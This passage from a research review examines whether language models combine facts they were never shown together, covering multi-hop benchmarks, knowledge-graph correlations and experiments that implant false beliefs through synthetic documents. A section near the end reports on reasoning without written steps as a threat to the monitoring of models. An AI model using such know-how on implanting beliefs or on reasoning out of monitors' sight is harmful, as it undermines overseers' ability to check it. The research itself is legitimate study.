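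In a further experiment, both facts were new but the bridge between them was a famous person. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, created three sets of 100 chains, each about a person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. In the set with real names, they shuffled the relationships, so a model might be taught that Barack Obama is married to Madonna and that Madonna was born in Mumbai. They trained six models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using adapters, small sets of extra parameters that are trained while the model's own stay fixed. The table shows how often the models answered the two-hop question correctly after one adapter had learned both kinds of fact.

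| People | Cities | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | Invented | 0–3% |
| Invented | Real | 3–9% |
| Real | Real | 6–11% |

A famous bridge was clearly not enough for the models to make the inference. Accuracy was slightly higher with real people than with the fully invented set, but much of that gain came with the real cities, which may just be easier to guess. The test was hard, however, because the new facts contradicted what the models already knew about these celebrities. A model that has learned Madonna's real birthplace may have trouble using the new one.

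Familiar names made a much larger difference once the models had been trained to write out the steps. Chen and colleagues trained one adapter on marriages and another on birthplaces, then combined them. Accuracy stayed below 10% for all kinds of names until the researchers added worked two-hop examples about other people to both adapters' training data. With these examples, the four models tested on both real and invented names scored 74% to 94% on real names and 5% to 42% on invented ones. When the examples left out the written steps, accuracy on real names never exceeded 12%.

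These figures measure something different from latent reasoning, since the model produces the name of the bridge before it uses it. The comparison isn't perfectly even either, because the models tested on real names had practised on invented ones, and the reverse. And combining adapters is a peculiar way to teach facts. In a simplified one-layer model, Chen and colleagues prove that adding two adapters together can't produce a chain. If one adapter changes Ann's employer to Orbis and the other changes Orbis's location to Oslo, then for a question about where Ann's employer is based, the scores change by

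a × (Orbis − old employer) + b × (Oslo − old location),

where a and b depend on how closely the question resembles the wording of each fact. The result is a blend of two answers, "Orbis" and "Oslo", when only the second is right.

The evidence therefore only partly supports the idea that a well-connected bridge helps models combine facts. Models can often combine a new fact with an old one through a famous bridge, but a famous bridge isn't enough for them to combine two new facts. It is also unclear whether links are what matter, because Scala and Tokyo have many links but also appear in millions of sentences, and none of these experiments varied links and frequency separately. A direct test would teach a model two facts about some invented companies and fifty about others, keep the amount of text about each company the same, and check which companies the model can use as bridges.

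### Facts before consequences

Feng and colleagues also propose an explanation of how models acquire extractive structures. Suppose a model has already learned which city John Doe lives in, and its training text now mentions the language spoken in his city. The model can reduce its error by memorizing the new sentence, or by learning to retrieve the stored fact and infer the language from it. The second option is available only if the model has already learned the fact, so a model trained on the consequence first can only memorize it.

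To test this, the researchers invented a kind of inference that no model could have learned before. They assigned a random animal to each of a set of cities and made up two relations, "dax" and "wug". If Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained models on facts and consequences about 80 people, with the facts first, the consequences first, or both mixed together. The models then learned only the "dax" facts about new people, and the researchers tested them on the "wug" consequences.

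The models learned the training statements under all three training orders, but those that learned the consequences first were much worse at inferring consequences for new people. The pattern held in OLMo and in three other models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The OLMo model that learned consequences first still got slightly better at inferring them for new people, which the hypothesis doesn't explain.

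A measure of interconnectedness that ignores order cannot explain this finding, because the three training sets had the same knowledge graph, the same φ and the same sentences but produced different abilities. In ordinary pretraining, order may matter less for common facts, because they appear many times and some statements will come before some consequences by chance. A fact that appears only once or twice could easily come after its consequences.

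A second test looked for the learned procedure in the model's parameters. The researchers trained a model first on the facts F, which gave it the parameters W_F, and then on their consequences, which changed them to W_F,Impl. If their explanation is right, the change between these two points should contain a general method for getting from a "dax" fact to its consequence. They trained another copy on counterfactual facts F′, which placed the same people in different cities, and added the change to it:

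W_graft = W_F′ + (W_F,Impl − W_F).

If John Doe lived in Tokyo in the original facts but in London in the counterfactual ones, a model that had memorized the original answers would still connect him with Tokyo's animal, while one with a general method would connect him with London's. Adding the change from training on both the facts and their consequences improved the average rank of the correct counterfactual answer from 9.13 to 1.13. As a control, adding the change from training on the consequences alone improved it only to 8.38. The original answers also became more likely, so the model had partly memorized them, but it had mainly learned a method that worked on combinations of facts it had not seen.

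This is a more encouraging sign that models can fill in missing truths. A text doesn't have to state the consequences of a new fact if it has already stated enough consequences of similar facts, in a helpful order. As in the experiments on small models, though, models still need some of these examples.

### Adding text about a new fact

If links help a model use a new fact, then text that connects the fact to other subjects should work better than text that only repeats the fact. The most informative comparison comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which taught models false facts, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. It used synthetic document fine-tuning, in which one language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and similar documents that treat an invented claim as true, and another model trains on them.

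Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. This variety made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly, but a large difference when they asked about more distantly related topics, such as safety rules in commercial kitchens or the cost of maintaining bakery ovens. They conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate a claim with the rest of its knowledge.

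Varied documents add both new wordings and links between facts, so the experiment can't separate their effects. For example, an article on oven maintenance links the baking temperature to wear on the oven and also describes the temperature in new words. The chatbot experiment had already shown that new wordings help even when they add no links.

*Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) targets links more directly. Its method, EntiGraph, lists the entities in a small collection of documents and has a language model write about how pairs of them are related. Models trained on this text answered questions about the documents better than models trained on paraphrases. This fits the view that relations between entities matter, but the improvement could also come from variety, since text about many different pairs is more varied than a paraphrase. Such text can also introduce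 errors. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found more factual errors in synthetic documents than in real ones, though fewer when the process started from a larger collection of real text.

Consistency between documents also matters. Slocum and colleagues started with documents that contradicted one another on details and often mentioned the claim only vaguely. When they revised the documents to agree with a single detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, the model became much more likely to accept it. Stating the claim more clearly also made acceptance much more likely. Making the documents look more realistic mattered much less, and attributing them to famous institutions made no difference. So models seem to absorb a coherent set of statements more easily, even when all of them are false.

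### Facts that clash with what a model knows

Changing a fact about a real entity also tests its connections, because other facts should change with it. If Ann works for Orbis and a model learns that Orbis has moved to Bergen, the model should also change its answer about where Ann's employer is based. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024) call these further changes ripple effects and test for them with a set of questions called RippleEdits. They found that methods that directly edit a model's parameters often changed the target fact without consistently changing the facts that depend on it.

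Slocum and colleagues found the same weakness in a newer editing method, AlphaEdit. It often implanted one part or consequence of a claim but rarely a coherent belief. They use "belief" to mean that a claim affects the model's answers to related questions, survives challenges and resembles real knowledge inside the model. Training on synthetic documents worked much better. For example, a model trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

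Researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from plausible news to plain contradictions of basic science. In a separate test on a smaller Llama model, they checked whether a linear classifier could use the model's internal states to tell the implanted claims from true facts.

| Type of false claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | The classifier could not detect any of these |
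| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | It could not detect three out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | The model usually defended the claim, but the classifier detected it |
| Gross error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | The model often gave up the claim when challenged, and the classifier detected it |

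Models believed claims less firmly when the claims contradicted basic knowledge. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text that stated it. Such claims also took more varied documents to teach. When the researchers replaced 40,000 different documents with 2,000 repeated ones, belief in the more plausible claims hardly changed, but belief in one that contradicted basic knowledge fell from 80% to 50%.

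This partly supports Amodei's idea that falsehoods fit badly with everything else. But the plausible falsehoods fared well, and the models were poor at finding contradictions by reasoning. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, and told it to check for conflicts with what else it knew. Reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens had almost no effect. In one case the model recalled that recipes commonly recommend 350°F and still decided on 450°F. When a false claim has enough supporting text, the model can spread the error to related subjects instead of correcting it, as Burley's principle suggests.

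A claim's plausibility to the model before fine-tuning predicted the outcome fairly well. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false answers. In most of their tests, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between the 24 claims (r² near 0.6). The model's rating of each claim from 1 to 10 was a weaker predictor. Like the measure of "active" facts, the probability comes from the model and not from its training text, so we can't tell from it what made a claim implausible.

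The plausibility of a claim is different from the number of facts it is linked to, although the two often go together. The law of gravity is connected to planetary orbits, tides and much of physics, so a false version contradicts many other facts. But textbooks also state the correct law repeatedly, and repetition alone could make it hard to displace. An experiment to separate plausibility from the number of links would need false claims to which a model assigns the same low probability but which contradict different numbers of known facts.

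Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, show that a model can learn a general skill of accepting new claims. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts. Before each document, a special part of the prompt briefly stated its fact. They then put a false fact the model hadn't been trained on in the same place and asked about it. The original model treated the fact as its own knowledge, without mentioning the prompt, in 9% of answers. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. This isn't out-of-context reasoning, since the fact is in the prompt, but the answers included estimates several steps removed from the fact.

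When the researchers challenged the model, gross errors were again among the weakest cases. More surprisingly, so were events after the end of its training data, which had been the easiest to implant through documents. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that the model attributes these facts to the prompt because it knows nothing about the events. Such claims are easy to implant through training because they conflict with nothing the model knows, but the model may also have only the prompt to base them on.

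They also found that training a model on documents about a single false fact made it worse at telling real entities from invented ones, including ones unrelated to the fact, such as the made-up Ondari River. This damage went beyond anything the false claim logically implied. Even a belief that passes the usual tests may not guide what a model learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, report that synthetic documents predictably shaped the effects of later training when they introduced a new association, but not when they had to override an old one.

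## Tests of large models on facts they already know

Facts invented for experiments make up a tiny part of what a large model has learned. To learn what models infer from ordinary text, researchers have to ask about real facts, which makes a correct answer hard to interpret. If a model is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it could recall that she was born in 1984 and that Los Angeles held the Games that year. But it could also answer "United States" because that name often appears near hers, or because it is a common answer to questions about countries.

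### Ruling out remembered combinations

The Johansson question comes from *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* by Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), who found such shortcuts throughout earlier work. They checked Compositional Celebrities, a popular set of two-hop questions, against a public collection of training text. The celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document for 85% of the questions overall and for 100% of those about the capital of a celebrity's country.

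The researchers built their own test, SOCRATES, from pairs of linked facts in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. They chose facts that are probably well known but that people seldom write about together. The models' training text was mostly secret, so the researchers searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections instead. They dropped any question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document under any of their names.

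Some questions would have been too easy because the university's name suggests its country, as with the University of Washington. The researchers therefore asked two models to guess each country from the name alone and removed the questions where either guessed correctly. They also removed questions where a second route led to the same answer. The Johansson question fails this check because the United States is also her country of birth.

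The test itself had two more safeguards. The researchers repeated each question with the subject blanked out, asking only about "the year the person was born". If the model still answered correctly, they treated the answer as a possible guess and excluded the question. They also excluded correct answers in which the model had written down the bridge entity first. They then measured each model's latent composability on the remaining questions.

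When Yang and colleagues built a second set with almost the same mix of questions but without these precautions, measured latent composability was about three times as high.

### Countries and years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models from nine families. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two of the leading models of 2024, did best.

| Bridge entity | Questions in SOCRATES | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
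|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

(The other 91 questions have a city or a university as the bridge, too few for a reliable score.)

For example, one model knew that the Royal University of Law and Economics is in Cambodia and that Cambodia's national anthem is "Nokor Reach", and it could name the anthem of the university's country. In another case, a model knew that Nyenrode Business University was founded in 1946 and that Hermann Hesse won that year's Nobel Prize in Literature. But when asked who won the prize in the year the university was founded, it named Albert Camus, who won in 1957.

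The models did well on both types of question when they could write out the steps, which raised GPT-4o's overall score from 7.6% to 92.8%. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to work out the year silently before answering didn't help.

The country result comes from only 2.3% of the questions. The original selection was more balanced, but the filter removed most of the country questions because people and universities often appear in the same documents as facts about their countries. Each model's score is based on fewer than 166 questions, since it counts only those where the model knew both facts. Chance still can't explain the gap, because even with 100 usable questions, the margin of error on a score of 83% would be about seven percentage points either way, or somewhat more because many questions share a country.

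A more serious limitation is that the questions cover few subjects. Of the 166 country questions, 123 ask for a national anthem and 36 for a numeric country code, while most of the year questions ask who won a prize. The result might therefore reflect the anthems and prizes as much as the countries and years. The overall score also depends heavily on the mix of country and year questions. With equal numbers of each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have scored about 45% instead of 8.4%.

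Undetected co-occurrence probably doesn't explain these results. For the country questions, Yang and colleagues also searched for each subject and answer on Google, which indexed about 400 billion documents, and dropped any pair that appeared together. This left few questions, but for the five models that still had at least 30, latent composability fell by an average of only 3% of its original value.

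### Possible reasons for the gap

Having many links can't be enough to make an entity a good bridge, because years have many links too, yet they make worse bridges than countries. A country is linked to its cities, leaders, languages and millions of people, while a year is linked to everyone born and every company founded in it. Some kinds of link may still help more than others, and Yang and colleagues did not count the links of individual countries or years.

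SOCRATES doesn't control for how often an entity appears in the text either. Countries and recent years are both common in ordinary text, so it is not obvious which of them would benefit more from frequency.

The number of candidates is not a convincing explanation either. A model should find the right bridge more easily when it has fewer to choose from. There are about 200 countries, but the questions involve little more than 120 different years, because the first Nobel Prizes date from 1901 and most of the other events are more recent. Years may be easier to confuse with one another, however, because they appear in such similar sentences.

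The model's internal states seem to represent countries more clearly than years. Yang and colleagues took the internal state of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model at the end of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" and inserted it into an unrelated prompt that led the model to name whatever the state represented. The model named the correct bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year. This helps to locate the difference, but it doesn't explain why pretraining produced clearer states for countries. A clear state also may not be enough for a correct inference. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites earlier studies in which large models retrieved the right bridge but their higher layers failed to use it.

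Yang and colleagues suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that models may have seen facts about countries in combination more often. This hypothesis fits what Karmim and colleagues found with invented people. A writer might mention the anthem of an athlete's "home country" without naming the country, but few texts say who won a Nobel Prize in the year of somebody's birth. The co-occurrence filter doesn't rule out this explanation. It ensures that no document connects a particular university with "Nokor Reach", but other documents could still have taught the model to reach that anthem from an unnamed country. In the small-model experiments, training a model to use a fact as a second step in this way often made the fact usable in new combinations.

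A model trained on ordinary text can also infer a truth that the text never states, though the model that provides the clearest evidence, OLMo 7B, rarely did. Its complete training text is public, along with copies of the model saved at 557 points during training. Yang and colleagues found 110 questions for which OLMo at some point knew both facts, had not been trained on any stretch of text containing both the subject and the answer, and did not appear to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some stage of its training, and in 12 of those cases it began to do so only after learning both facts.

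### Chains through numbers

Newer models are much better at this, even with the kind of bridge that 2024 models failed on. By January 2026, leading models could answer many questions like "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" without writing out any steps. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Most of the questions have a number as a bridge, such as an age, an atomic number or the number of seats in a state legislature.

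| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts in which the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. These numbers carry no information but give the model more tokens to compute over. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions. Gemini's scores are a little less certain than the other models' because its reasoning can't be switched off, and the test could only reject answers with visible reasoning.

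The two facts in each question have almost nothing to do with each other. Tesla's age at death, for example, is no evidence about radon. In a knowledge graph, the number 86 would link a huge number of otherwise unrelated subjects. Models can evidently chain facts that don't support one another, so success on two-hop questions is weak evidence that a model makes use of how truths support one another.

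When the questions were limited to a narrower set of well-known facts, Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. The narrower set also left out some types of question and changed the worked examples in the prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity. Still, if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle for every model, Gemini 3 Pro should have improved too.

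### Longer chains

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models on chains of up to six facts, with written reasoning switched off. They built the chains from random walks through a graph of popular Wikidata entities, keeping only relations with a single answer, such as a film's director or a person's birth year. They dropped any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two non-adjacent entities. For each model, they counted only the chains in which it knew every fact.

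The main results come from three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. Answering from memory, they got 37% to 64% of two-step questions right, but no more than 12% of questions with four or more steps. On six-step questions, they scored between 2% and 6%.

This decline is steeper than it would be if every join were equally hard. In that case, a model that joins two facts successfully 64% of the time would get through the three joins in a four-step chain about 26% of the time (0.64³). Even the best model managed less than half that rate. Either each join becomes harder as the chain grows, or longer chains contain more of the facts that are hard for models to combine.

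The two-step scores are much higher than those on SOCRATES, but the tests aren't directly comparable because the models are two years newer and the relations differ. *ImplicitHop* also has a weaker check for shortcuts, because two entities with no direct link in Wikidata may still appear together in thousands of documents. One sample question asks for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and an article about the film could easily mention when Steven Spielberg was born.

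Detkov and colleagues then put the facts in the prompt, mixed with 16 other chains that used the same relations. They replaced the real names with invented ones, so the models couldn't rely on memory. All three models now answered every two-step question correctly and at least 94% of three-step questions. Their accuracy also fell on longer questions. Kimi, the best of the three, scored 81% at four steps and 29% at six. When the prompt used real names, so the models could also draw on memory, they scored between 36% and 71% at six steps.

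Models therefore combine facts in the prompt much more easily than facts they have to recall, although the logical connections are the same. Even combining facts in the prompt isn't a skill that models automatically learn from large amounts of text. In Allen-Zhu (2025), *Physics of Language Models*, models with up to 8 billion parameters read three people's birth years, followed by statements that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The models then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. After pretraining on a trillion tokens, they did not reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The best reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts. Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of such reasoning early in pretraining.

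Even large models have trouble following some links when the prompt lists all of them. In a second test by Detkov and colleagues, the prompt described a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of connected pairs. The three models could nearly always name a neighbour of a given point, but they could name a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. This task is harder than following one labelled chain because the model has to consider several routes and rule out points that are also direct neighbours. Extra links can therefore make an inference harder by adding wrong paths, but the test doesn't measure this effect because the networks all averaged about three links per point.

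### Reliable knowledge and later training

These tests count a fact as known if the model can answer one question about it. But a model that gets a date right in one wording may get it wrong in another, so its failure on a two-hop question might be a failure of recall. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore required a model to answer each part of the question correctly by itself and to answer consistently across several wordings of each fact. Adding the consistency requirement removed between 15% and 44% of the cases that the first requirement alone would have accepted. Some apparent failures to combine facts are therefore due to unreliable recall.

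Many failures remained. The test has 390 questions about dates and the order of events, each requiring two to 11 facts. The simplest ask which of two things came first. Three fairly small models knew the individual facts about equally well but differed widely in how accurately they answered these questions.

| Model | Main method of later training | Reliability on single facts | Failures on two-fact questions |
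|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Rewards for answers that can be checked | 87.7% | 0 of 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Human feedback | 89.9% | 3 of 25 |
| DeepHermes-3 | Imitating written reasoning | 88.0% | 9 of 19 |

The samples are very small, and the models had different pretraining, which could account for some of the difference. A more controlled experiment started from a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and rewarded it for correct answers to questions that combine facts. This training cut the failure rate on four-fact questions by 45 to 62 percentage points, while the model's reliability on single facts changed by only one to three points. The facts and the links between them were the same before and after, so a measure of how connected the facts are would have predicted no change.

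The form of the question mattered as much as its length. Among questions needing four facts, Qwen3-8B failed 38.5% of the 13 that asked it to step forward from one event to the next and 92.9% of the 14 that asked it to rank events. These samples are small, but the results agree with the earlier finding that different ways of combining the same facts can differ greatly in difficulty.

### Models of late 2026

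The results for open models in *ImplicitHop* don't show the limits of the strongest systems. Without writing out steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to manage at most around four or five hops on questions where at least one fact is somewhat rare. The limit for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was around two or three.

Broader tests show the same jump. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks reasoning without visible steps because people who monitor a model can't read what it doesn't write. The institute's December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the figures for mathematics. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take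 a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best model.

Researchers call such a figure a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found that the horizon without a chain of thought had doubled roughly every year. Using data up to April 2026, they forecast that it could pass seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that Astra passed that mark within months and was much better than earlier models at tasks that require sequential steps, including multi-hop look-ups.

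Most of the information needed to solve a mathematics problem is in the question, so these figures are weak evidence of how well Astra combines facts from different parts of its training text. They also aren't broken down by type of fact, so they can't show whether the gap between facts about countries and facts about years has closed.

These tests do show that success depends heavily on the model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when they have lower perplexity after pretraining, meaning that they predict text better. Some changes to a model's architecture also helped, as looping the layers did in the small-model experiments. A later model may therefore draw an inference that an earlier one missed, even if the relevant facts appear in the training text in the same way.

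### Shortcuts and support

Tests on known facts show that the kind of fact matters, at least for the models of 2024, but they can't establish that connectedness is the reason. Researchers can't add links to Cambodia in the training text of a finished model and see what changes, so they can only compare existing entities. A country and a year differ in their links, but also in how often they appear, how people write about them and what questions can be asked about them.

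The precautions against shortcuts create a further problem because they exclude truths with several independent sources of support, which are the kind Amodei's hope relies on. Suppose Ann lives in Oslo and her employer is also based there. The rule in *ImplicitHop* would exclude the question of where her employer is based, but keep the same question about Ben, whose home the graph doesn't give. This is right for a test of two-hop reasoning, since it removes a possible shortcut. But if most people live near their work, Ann's home is also real evidence of where her employer is based, and these tests can't distinguish such support from a shortcut.

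The filter in SOCRATES has a similar effect. It keeps a question only if its subject and answer never appear in the same document, so it is most likely to remove questions about densely connected, widely discussed subjects. The country questions that remain are about unusually isolated pairs, such as a little-known university and a seldom-mentioned anthem. The score of over 80% shows that models can connect such pairs through a well-known country, but not how much better they would do with several routes to the answer.

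A fairer comparison would keep the type of question fixed and vary the bridge. For example, it could ask for the anthems of many universities' countries and check whether models do better when the country has more links, after controlling for how often the training text names the country and how often the anthem appears in combined statements. Those counts are unavailable for most large models. OLMo's training text is open, but the model combined facts so rarely that there would be only 13 successes to analyze.

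## Correlational studies: what else predicts a model's knowledge

Comparing many entities might show the contribution of links more clearly than comparing countries with years. Several teams have recorded what a model knows about each of thousands of real entities or facts, and looked for properties that correlate with the model knowing more.

### Knowledge homophily

Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models*, laid knowledge graphs over models' answers. They turned each link into a sentence and told the model to reply "True" or "False". An entity's knowledge score, K, is the share of its links that the model accepts as true. Homophily measures how similar an entity's score is to those of its neighbours:

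H(v) = 1 − the average of |K(v) − K(u)| over all neighbours u of v.

Suppose a model accepts every fact in Ann's graph except that Ben works for Orbis. Ben scores 0, Orbis scores 0.75, and every other entity scores 1. Orbis's score differs from Ben's by 0.75 and from those of Ann, Oslo and Dana by 0.25 each. The average difference is 0.375, so the homophily of Orbis is 0.625.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 on five graphs. Three contained general knowledge, one covered politics and one covered genes, drugs and diseases. On every graph, the most common homophily values were around 0.8. Entities were also more like their real neighbours than like the same number of randomly chosen entities on all five graphs.

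A model that guessed could also produce a homophily of 0.8. If every entity had eight links and the model answered by tossing a coin, most scores would be near one half, and two random entities would have an average homophily of about 0.80. The comparison with random entities allows for this, but not for the link that two neighbours share, which counts towards both their scores. In the example, the model's answer about Ben's employer lowers both Ben's score and Orbis's. If every entity had only two links, coin tosses would give an average homophily of 0.75 for neighbours and 0.625 for random pairs. Some of the reported difference must therefore come from counting the same answer twice. Leaving the shared link out of both scores would have avoided this.

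An entity's neighbours also help predict what a model knows about it. In a companion paper, *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge*, Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained programs to estimate the scores of entities they had not yet asked the model about. Programs that ignored the graph were wrong by 0.14 to 0.30 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding information about neighbours usually reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.04. The gain is small, and the shared link may account for part of it.

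None of this shows that a model inferred one fact from another. A text that covers Norwegian companies thoroughly will probably state where Orbis is based, who founded it and who works there. A model trained on that text could learn each fact separately and would still have similar scores for all these entities. Detkov and colleagues found that knowing neighbouring facts doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them.

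Another problem is that every statement in the true-or-false test was true, so a model that accepted everything would get a perfect knowledge score. The comparison with random entities would reveal this if the model did it for every subject, but a model might instead accept any plausible sentence about a footballer and reject any sentence about an obscure gene. Footballers mostly link to other footballers and genes to other genes, so the results would look like clustered knowledge.

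In one experiment, Sahu and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 4,000 facts from each graph, most of them chosen because the models probably didn't know them. Afterwards, the models accepted 68% of held-out true statements on average, up from 50%. These statements involved none of the entities in the fine-tuning facts, so the models are very unlikely to have inferred them from those facts. The models may simply have become more likely to say "true".

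### Links and mentions

The companion paper also found that, for all five models, entities with more links (higher degree) had higher knowledge scores, although the trend was much weaker on T-REx, a graph drawn from Wikipedia. Sahu and colleagues think the likely reason is frequency, since entities with many links tend to appear in more training text, while even the poorly linked entities in T-REx have Wikipedia coverage.

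The researchers also tested other graph measures. Scores generally rose with clustering, the extent to which an entity's neighbours are linked to one another. Of these measures, clustering is the closest to the idea of truths that support one another, since a triangle of links offers a second route to each fact. But the researchers again suggest a simpler explanation, that text about a close-knit group mentions its members repeatedly. Results were inconsistent for closeness, which measures how few steps separate an entity from the rest of the graph. GPT-4o's scores tended to be high for both the most central and the most remote entities.

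Frequency alone could produce the trend with degree. In a hypothetical test of 200 held-out facts, each about a different entity, a model's success might depend only on how often its training text mentions the entity. It would get 20% right when mentions are rare and 80% right when they are common.

| | Rarely mentioned | Often mentioned | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few links | 80 facts, 20% right | 20 facts, 80% right | 32% right |
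| Many links | 20 facts, 20% right | 80 facts, 80% right | 68% right |

A researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that having many links doubles accuracy, though links have no effect. Comparing entities with similar numbers of mentions prevents this error only if the researcher counts mentions accurately. Suppose the count puts one entity in five in the wrong column. Among the entities labelled as rarely mentioned, accuracy would then be 24% for those with few links and 50% for those with many. Most studies of large models have only rough estimates of how often entities are mentioned, so a false effect could easily remain after they adjust for frequency.

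Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built a graph of 432,562 facts checked against Wikidata and counted how often 200,000 Wikipedia articles mentioned each entity. The logarithms of an entity's incoming links and its mentions had a correlation of 0.41, so each accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the other. If these figures are right, researchers could find plenty of entities with many links and few mentions. However, the paper's examples include the American sports broadcaster ESPN, with only one mention in all those articles. That seems far too low, so the count probably missed some mentions, and the true correlation may be higher.

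In the paper's main experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured damage to existing knowledge. They fine-tuned four models on false facts, such as that the capital of France is Lyon, and then asked about true facts up to five links away that the models had previously got right. The models now got about 36% of these wrong. They were more likely to lose a fact if many links pointed to its answer, though one might expect the opposite if well-connected truths reinforced each other.

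But this isn't a test of inference, because most of the facts that the models lost would still be true if Lyon were the capital. The damage was also broad. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B lost 94% of the facts one link away and 75% of those five links away. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated an entity's connections from the type of relation or from how often text states the whole fact. They also report that changing a well-connected fact generally does more damage to other facts, but in their breakdown of the Qwen3.5-9B experiment, changing poorly connected facts did slightly more (85% against 81%).

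### How much text covers a topic

Frequency has stronger evidence behind it as a predictor of recall. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored the references for authenticity and relevance, and estimated each topic's coverage by the number of works about it in OpenAlex, an index of research. Their main analysis used 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and gave the formula

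quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the model's size in billions of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Model size accounted for 42% of the variation in quality, and coverage for another 18%. According to the formula, making a model ten times larger improves its references as much as choosing a topic with about 1,600 times as many works.

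Even a very large model knows less about subjects that fewer works cover. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change, the subject of about 1.2 million works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, the subject of 32 works.

Smith and colleagues point out that a high S could mean more repetition or more to know, because researchers who write more about a topic both repeat its best-known facts and add new ones. The same ambiguity affects their second analysis, which looked at the papers that models recalled correctly. The median paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, which fits the idea that larger models need fewer repetitions to learn something. But each citation repeats a paper's title and also links it to another paper, so a paper's degree (its number of links) and the frequency of its title are almost the same number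 in a citation network.

### How often a text mentions both ends of a fact

A more specific predictor is how often the subject and the answer appear together. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted these co-occurrences in the training text of three open models to study when a model represents a relation linearly. The relation between musicians and their instruments is linear if a single formula, Ws + b, roughly converts the model's internal state for any musician (s) into its state for the right instrument. They tested the formula by using it to edit these states, for example changing the state for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet", and recorded how often such edits worked.

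Success correlated more strongly with the logarithm of a relation's average co-occurrence count for subject and answer (0.82) than with mentions of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). For a company, this means that how often text mentions it together with the fact in question predicts success better than the company's fame does.

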